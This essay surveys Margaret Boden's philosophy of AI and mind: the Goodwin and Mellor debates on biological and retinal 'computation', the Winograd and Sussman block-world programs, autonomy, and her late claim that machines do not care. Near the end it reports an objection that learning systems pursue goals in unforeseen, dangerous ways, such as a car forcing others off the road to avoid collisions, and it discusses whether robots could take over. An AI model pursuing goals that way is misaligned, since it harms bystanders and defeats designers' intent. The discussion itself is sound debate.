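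Animals inherit such rules, which Goodwin regards as products of evolution and not as laws of physics. He draws on Noam Chomsky's argument that people know the rules of grammar without having learned them. If having those rules built into the brain counts as knowledge, Goodwin thinks, so does having rules for building a leg. He defines knowledge as a useful description of some aspect of the world which helps its possessor to survive and reproduce. An organism's biological clock embodies knowledge of day and night, for example, because it re-enacts their cycle. Genes contain hypotheses, which the organism tests by making proteins. A bacterium's gene for an enzyme that digests milk sugar has no effect until the bacterium makes the enzyme and the enzyme breaks down some sugar.

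The most striking example is an embryo repairing itself. If an experimenter removes some of the tissue that would have formed an amphibian's tail, tissue that would have become muscle in the middle of its back forms tail instead. This happens whether the experimenter uses surgery, burning or ultrasound. Goodwin compares this repair with Descartes's description of the creative use of language. The embryo's responses have unlimited variety, no outside stimulus dictates them, and they suit the situation because they lead towards a complete animal.

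Boden accepted part of this. According to the reply to her in Boden and Mellor, she defended Goodwin's use of cognitive terms for certain biological processes on the grounds that what a representation stands for is arbitrary (not determined by the material it is made of) and depends on context. In the printed sentence "It's 20°C", for example, the ink has no natural connection with warmth, and the sentence is about the place and time in which someone produces it. Hormones are a plausible biological example. Adrenaline relaxes the muscles around the airways but tightens blood vessels in the skin, because the cells that receive it respond differently.

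These two features support much less than Goodwin wanted. He also hoped that biologists would adopt the philosophy of A. N. Whitehead, who regarded creative activity as the basic kind of being and rejected any sharp division between living and lifeless things. One can describe a hormone as a signal without accepting Whitehead's philosophy. Goodwin still distinguished organisms from minds, because he thought that human symbols have a freedom that the fixed codes of biology lack.

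### Does the retina compute?

The arbitrariness test drew criticism in 1984, when Boden and Mellor debated a later paper of hers at an Aristotelian Society symposium. Her model of a good computational theory was David Marr's account of vision. Marr proposed that seeing starts with a record of how bright the image is at each point on the retina. The visual system uses this record to work out edges, then surfaces as they lie relative to the viewer, and finally the shapes of objects. Each stage is a representation computed from earlier ones.

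Mellor asks why we should say that each stage of vision is "computed" from the one before. A round bubble of volume V has a surface area of (36π)^(1/3) × V^(2/3), so we can compute its area from its volume, but the bubble doesn't compute anything. Similarly, even if a scientist can calculate each stage of vision from the one before, it doesn't follow that the visual system does.

One possible difference, which Mellor takes seriously, is that the retina has beliefs about the light that falls on it. He had no beliefs about brightness values across his retinas, at least until he read Marr, and reading Marr did not improve his eyesight, so the beliefs would have to belong to the retina. He doesn't require the retina to be conscious or able to talk, and he agrees that a believer can have parts with beliefs of their own. Boden had compared a network of simple units, each influencing its neighbours,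 to a class of "highly opinionated schoolchildren", and Mellor accepts that such a class believes things.

But he thinks parts of the eye fail a more basic requirement. Beliefs cause actions only in combination with desires. The belief that it is raining leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella, but it might lead a child who wants to get wet to leave hers behind. The retina's response to light causes the next stage without needing to combine with anything like a desire. Calling it a belief therefore either adds nothing or credits the retina with a structure it doesn't have. This seems right, and applies equally to the rest of the optic pathway.

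A representation might still not be a belief. Boden's two features, arbitrariness and dependence on context, are meant to mark the difference, but Mellor argues that bubbles have both. The temperature of an ideal gas is pV/nR, where p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas and R is a constant that is the same for every gas. A given volume can therefore go with many temperatures, depending on the pressure outside and how much gas is in the bubble, and the kind of gas, such as helium or nitrogen, makes no difference. So the bubble's volume is as arbitrary and as dependent on context as the retina's response. If these features were enough for cognition, physics would be cognitive too, and calling psychology computational would tell us nothing special about it.

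Mellor proposes a different test for representation, which is whether something was made or evolved to produce beliefs or other attitudes. Photographs and the fluid in a thermometer pass. The early stages of vision, including the retina, also pass because they evolved to give us beliefs about what is in front of us. Mellor therefore accepts that Marr's theory makes sense and may well be true.

Boden could accept this test for vision, but it excludes Goodwin's embryo, in which nothing evolved to produce beliefs. She could defend the embryo with a broader test, which asks only whether a state evolved or was designed to stand for something and guide a later process accordingly. The numbered cells in a newt's leg might pass, since their values control what grows between them, while the bubble would still fail. But the signals controlling a kidney would probably pass too, so the broader test is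 better at separating living things from bubbles than minds from kidneys.

Mellor also argues that computational psychology can explain how people form beliefs, including by seeing, but not much else. If computation means drawing inferences from representations, it deals only with what someone represents, which is the same whether she believes, hopes or fears that it is raining. But the differences between these attitudes matter even for inference. A swimmer who believes that the sea is warm and full of jellyfish can infer that it is warm, but a swimmer who fears that it is warm and full of jellyfish needn't fear that it is warm. Pain is a further problem because, on Mellor's view, pain represents nothing, so there is nothing to draw inferences from. Boden herself had doubted that computational psychology would explain how attitudes change.

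Colby's neurosis program can turn "I hate my father" into "My father hates me". This step isn't an inference, and the truth of the new sentence doesn't matter, because Colby designed the rule to reduce anxiety. The example counts against Mellor's claim that computational theories have no ideal to offer except preserving truth. Another program, the General Problem Solver, handles the same description differently depending on whether it is stored as the goal or as the current state, which is at least a crude version of the difference between wanting and believing.

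The definition of computation as drawing inferences is too narrow for some of the best examples of computational psychology. Boden's "minimal definition" of the field, which Mellor also quotes, fits them better because it covers any computational process that constructs, organises or transforms mental representations. Mellor can correctly reply that a goal differs from a belief in what it causes, so the distinction belongs to a theory of what attitudes do and not to a theory of inference. But a programmer can build those differences into a model. Pain is harder to model. A number that triggers a rewriting rule can have some of the effects of anxiety, but there is no reason to think that it produces a feeling of pain.

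## Human values in a mechanistic world, and what reviewers made of the claim

If people come to think of themselves as machines, they may stop believing that they are free or that they matter. Boden addressed this worry in *Human Values in a Mechanistic Universe*, a 1977 lecture that became an essay in the last part of the book.

Boden began with cremation, which the Catholic Church had no theological objection to and allowed during epidemics. She said that the Church forbade it in normal times because it feared that the sight would weaken belief in bodily resurrection. Mourners at a burial know that the body will decay, which already makes resurrection hard to believe in, and watching it turn to ash within minutes makes belief harder still. According to Boden, the ban dated from demonstrations at which French Freemasons burned their dead and jeered that they wouldn't rise again. (She was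 out of date here, because the Church had lifted its general ban in 1963.) A god who could rebuild a body from bones could presumably rebuild it from ash, but the Church doubted that theology alone would persuade people who had watched a body burn.

Boden thought the image of people as machines threatens belief in freedom and human worth in a similar way. Most people picture a machine as being like a clock, which has no idea what it is doing. Someone who sees herself that way may stop feeling responsible for her actions, even if no argument has shown that she isn't. Nobody can forbid physiology as the Church could forbid cremation. Boden's remedy was a richer image of machines, including ones that have goals and reconsider their plans.

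Two scientists had recently drawn bleaker conclusions. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner argued in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that the environment controls what people do. He equated dignity with the credit people are given for their achievements, so on his view a pianist deserves no credit for her playing if her surroundings produced it. The French biologist Jacques Monod argued in *Chance and Necessity* that the universe has no purpose, and that it is a mistake to look for values in nature, as "animist" moral systems do. He thought people have to choose their values, and he recommended an "ethics of knowledge" that starts from a commitment to objective truth. Boden agreed with both men that everything people do depends on physical causes. But Skinner rejected inner purposes and Monod left values outside the world that science describes, while Boden wanted to explain how part of that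 world could have both purposes and values.

### Programs that give reasons

One of Boden's examples was Terry Winograd's program, which conversed in typed English about coloured blocks and pyramids on a simulated table and moved them with a simulated arm. She took an excerpt from a 44-item dialogue in his book *Understanding Natural Language* (1972).

Suppose the user tells the program to put a red block on a green one that has a pyramid on top. The program sets a subgoal of clearing the green block, and moves the pyramid to achieve it. It also records which goal each action served. If the user asks why it moved the pyramid, the program looks one step up in this record and answers that it did so to clear the green block. If the user asks why it did that, it answers that it was making space for the red block. If the user asks why once more, it answers that the user asked it to.

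A talking doll could produce the same sentences from a recording, but the goals the program cites really did cause its movements. If the user had asked for something else, it would not have moved the pyramid. So a purposive explanation can be true of a machine, at least in that it correctly identifies which stored goal led to which action.

Boden also cited a program by Gerald Sussman that learns from its own faulty plans. Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table, and someone asks for A on B and B on C. The program takes the requests in order and puts A on B. But it can only move a block that has nothing on top, so to move B it has to take A off. It ends with B on C and A back on the table. The program detects that preparing for the second goal undid the first, and reverses the order. It also records this type of fault and can check for it in later plans before carrying them out.

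Sussman's program had a limited understanding of its task. If C starts on top of A, and the goals are to put A on B and B on C, neither order works well. Putting A on B first gets in the way of moving B, and putting B on C first buries A under two blocks. A child can see that C should go on the table first, then B on C, then A on B. The program couldn't find this solution because it tried to finish one goal before starting the other.

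### From blocks to moral choice

These programs support Boden's claim about purpose better than her claims about subjectivity and freedom. Winograd's program has a model of its surroundings and its own actions. But the blocks exist only in the computer's memory, so the model and the world are the same data, and the program can't be mistaken about where a pyramid is. Colby's model of paranoia, which Boden also cites, is a better example of a subjective view because it can treat a harmless remark as a threat. Subjectivity usually also means that seeing or wanting things feels like something, and neither program is evidence of that.

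Sussman's program is a good answer to Skinner on one point, because it can respond differently to the same request before and after learning from a mistake. Its present surroundings alone therefore don't determine what it does. Skinner could rightly reply that its past surroundings produced the lesson, but the lesson is now part of the program, and nobody can explain the program's next plan without it. This makes room for self-control, though it won't satisfy a critic who thinks freedom requires a gap in physical causation.

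Moral choice is harder to find in a program that builds towers. When Sussman's program corrects itself, it works out how it should have put A on B and B on C, but it can't assess whether it should build the tower at all. Similarly, the explanations Winograd's program gives end with "because you asked me to", a poor defence for a soldier who has shot a prisoner. People can end their explanations with something they want for its own sake. Boden called such wants intrinsic interests, and discussed them in her first book as "stopping-points" for explanation.

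Her reply depended on a particular theory of ethics. Vesey (1978), in his *Foreword* to the published lectures, reported that Boden drew analogies between complicated computers and moral thinking as *prescriptivists* understand it. Prescriptivism, a view associated with R. M. Hare, holds that moral judgements prescribe conduct rather than state facts. On this view, as Boden put it, morality is a matter of proclaiming, and preferably following, priorities for conduct. A program can have priorities. Boden's notes include Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, whose robots must obey people but give priority to not harming them, so such a robot could refuse to shoot the prisoner.

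The philosopher Stuart Hampshire attacked "computational morality" in the same lecture series. He thought that people who try to weigh every argument explicitly before acting model private choice on public debate and end up pretending. In his view, a rational person needs to be perceptive as well as good at arguing, and may never become aware of her reasons. For example, a host may change the subject because a guest looks embarrassed, without weighing any arguments.

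Part of this objection doesn't apply to Boden's view, because a program can use information that it never reports, and she had already said that much of the knowledge behind an intention is unconscious. But Hampshire's point about perceptiveness is serious. A program can easily rank "don't embarrass guests" above "finish the story", but noticing the embarrassment was far beyond the programs Boden cited.

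Vesey raised two further difficulties. The first came from another lecturer, Susan Khin Zaw, who had argued that an irresistible impulse is the agent's own, and is irresistible because the agent has no reasons for it that anyone could argue against. Vesey suspected that Boden could find a computer analogue, and one isn't hard to find. A robot's program could contain a goal that its planning procedures can't revise, which would be different from an outside signal that jerks the robot's arm. Vesey then asked whether even the most intelligent computer could recognise absolute goodness. Boden can fairly reply that it is no clearer that people can, and Vesey conceded that the capacity might be rare.

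### Whether optimism can be justified

In an earlier essay, *Optimism* (1966), Boden examined how much there is to argue about when someone says that the world is basically good. There may seem to be little if moral judgements don't state facts. She began by observing that people secretly envy the optimist but publicly despise him.

The Polish philosopher Stanisław Jedynak summarised Boden's argument in *Artykuły o treści etycznej w „Philosophy” (1965-1966)*, a survey of the journal's articles on ethics. Boden blamed optimism's decline partly on the decline of religion and partly on philosophers from Hume to Sartre who treated moral positions as subjective or even irrational. She rejected the conclusion that optimism is beyond rational discussion, but set aside optimism that is merely a temperament. Massin, in *Defining Optimisms*, adds that she also dismissed the habit of looking on the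 bright side, because nobody can justify it.

In Boden's view, a proper optimistic system consists of factual claims, a standard of value, and an assessment of the facts by that standard. For example, someone might claim that people are living longer, hold that long life is good, and conclude that things are improving. A critic can challenge the factual claim, the standard or the conclusion.

Boden thought that actual optimists often failed on more than one of these points. They chose convenient facts and used very different standards. Herbert Spencer and Nietzsche thought that aggression and the desire for power lead to good, while Bentham praised egoism. Some standards were partly justified, such as the claim that pleasure is good because it is useful to the organism, but people often misapplied even these. She concluded that optimistic systems fail because they are inadequately justified,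 not because they are optimistic.

This is a sensible test, and Boden could apply it to her own hopes for computing. Her standard in 1977 was that subjectivity, purpose and freedom are worth having, which few of her opponents would deny. Her factual claim, that computing explains how a physical system can have them, was much more open to dispute.

### Two modes of writing

Hilary Putnam challenged the factual part of Boden's claim in the *London Review of Books* on 4 February 1982. He was not hostile to the general approach, having argued in the 1960s that mental states resemble the states of a computing machine. But he called the book "somewhat breathless" and thought that Boden alternated between a "disclaimer mode" and a "selling mode". In the first, she denied that computers could in principle be conscious, or could have intentional states except metaphorically. In the second, she wrote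 that "We now have machines with a point of view of their own". Putnam quoted her as saying that these machines deliberate about what they should do and what they should not have done, which fairly describes Sussman's program if one takes "deliberate" loosely.

The two modes look contradictory, because having a point of view on something seems to require intentionality. But Boden ends the same passage with a more modest claim, that a richer image of machines suggests how "subjectivity, purpose and freedom can characterise parts of the material world". On this reading, the programs illustrate how a physical system could have a point of view, without having one themselves. Similarly, an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, can show how eclipses happen using a lamp in place of the Sun.

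This reconciles most of what she says, but it raises a problem. The orrery explains eclipses because we know they depend on how the bodies line up with the light. Boden could likewise say that purpose depends on a stored goal that guides the choice of action. But nobody could say which features of the brain a model of consciousness had to copy, so the programs may leave out what makes a person's point of view literal. Boden would have done better to write that we now have machines with *models* of their own.

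The *British Journal of Psychiatry* published a three-quarter-page review in June 1982. In March 1983, Steve Gray gave the book a D in *Creative Computing*. He found a few passages interesting but thought most of the magazine's readers would see the essays as "intellectual trivia", written by "one PhD for other PhDs". He quoted as evidence a sentence about the "morphological-behavioral continuity" of organisms and their biological clocks.

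Gray didn't assess the arguments, and he was writing for a magazine for computer hobbyists, who weren't the natural audience for a symposium paper on embryos. His complaint still matters for this part of the book, because Boden wanted to change an image that she thought was harming ordinary people, and she couldn't do that if they gave up reading.

### Autonomy by degrees

Boden wrote more accessibly about the problem in a later paper, *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993). It starts with the American writer Studs Terkel's interviews with workers about their jobs. A spot welder said "I'm a machine", a receptionist said a monkey could do her job, and others called themselves robots. Boden also quotes the therapist Rollo May, who thought modern science was undermining people's experience of themselves as responsible.

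This is weak evidence that a scientific image harms anyone. The welder's job gave him so little to decide that he could have felt like a machine without ever hearing of behaviourism. Boden herself concludes that inhuman working conditions, not science, had compromised these workers' autonomy.

Boden's main argument is that autonomy is a matter of degree, along three dimensions. She uses this account to reconcile two intuitions. Skinner's readers tend to assume that the more the environment determines someone's behaviour, the less autonomous that person is. Some roboticists of the early 1990s thought almost the opposite. They built insect-like robots that responded directly to their surroundings, and regarded a robot that followed a plan worked out in advance as a puppet.

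One aspect of autonomy is how far a creature's response depends on its own history as well as its present surroundings. A dog that avoids a man who once kicked it has more autonomy in this respect than a moth that flies towards any lamp. Another is how far the mechanisms that control the creature's behaviour developed within it rather than being imposed from outside. The last is how far the creature can reflect on these mechanisms or change them to suit its wider interests, as a smoker does when she notices that she lights up whenever she is bored and starts carrying chewing gum.

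Winograd's program scores low on most of this. It uses a record of what it has done, but Winograd designed its methods and it can't revise them. Sussman's program does better because it modifies its plans, though only to achieve goals that someone gives it. The difference between these programs and people is large, but Boden can describe it without supposing that people are exempt from physical causation.

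The dimension about self-generated mechanisms is the least convincing on its own. Boden illustrates it with Craig Reynolds's simulation of flocking, in which each simulated bird keeps its distance from nearby objects, matches the speed of its neighbours and moves towards the centre of those around it. The flock divides around an obstacle and rejoins, although the rules apply only to individual birds. This behaviour is self-organised, but we wouldn't credit the flock with integrity because of it. Reflection matters much more to responsibility, and Boden thought older AI programs with explicit plans were more helpful here than artificial insects.

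She also pointed out that a fully determined process can be unpredictable, and that people sometimes can't know what they will choose until they choose it. This is true, but it gives little support to the idea that people are autonomous, since the weather is also hard to predict and has no real autonomy.

Boden concluded that AI increases our respect for human minds. In *Artificial Intelligence: Cannibal or Missionary?* (2007) she again argued that AI can teach people how powerful and complex the mind is. Sussman's three blocks are a good example, since few people would have guessed that stacking them was difficult until someone tried to program it. She also warned that people may greatly overestimate how well a program can reason if it seems to have common sense, and that they should not hand over human responsibility to it.

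### Machines that do not care

Boden emphasised the difference between people and machines even more strongly in a lecture at Cambridge in June 2018. *Aeon* published an adapted version as *Robot says: Whatever*. She opened with John Marcher, a character in Henry James's *The Beast in the Jungle*, who learns too late that nobody has ever really mattered to him. Unlike other people, he resembles AI systems, "for which nothing matters". The New York Times, in *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), highlighted her conclusion that robots won't want to take over society, because a computer's "goals" are "empty of feeling".

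This fits the cautious passages that Putnam had noticed in 1982, so it was not a complete change of mind. But Boden was now defending human values by pointing to a difference between programs and people, where in 1977 she had used their similarities. According to Velcro City's *Cold equations in the care vacuum*, which quotes the essay, she argued that relying too heavily on computer "carers" would betray their users' human dignity. A machine can remind a widower to take his pills, but whether he gets better doesn't matter to it.

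The prediction about robots taking over is weaker than the claim about caring. A post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities objected that a system can do dangerous things without human motives, and that learning systems were already meeting their goals in ways their designers hadn't foreseen. A self-driving car, for example, might try to avoid collisions by forcing everyone else off the road. This objection is right, since Winograd's program moves the pyramid out of the way even though it doesn't care about its red block.

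It is also unclear why a machine could never care. The post treats social life as Boden's main reason, and raises the question of why computers couldn't take part in it. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions* describes a more biological argument, in which living things need food, warmth and shelter to survive, and hormones and neurotransmitters help them meet these needs, whereas a computer's goals come from people. David Silbersweig, a psychiatrist quoted by the institute, accepted this contrast for present machines but thought a non-human system might one day have some form of subjectivity, though it would be hard to verify.

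Boden can't reject his suggestion just because machines are physical, since on her own view people are physical too. She would have to show that caring depends on being alive, or on some other physical feature that computers lack. If caring does depend on such a feature, programs can still illustrate how a hungry man plans a trip to the baker's, but not why he minds when the shop is shut.
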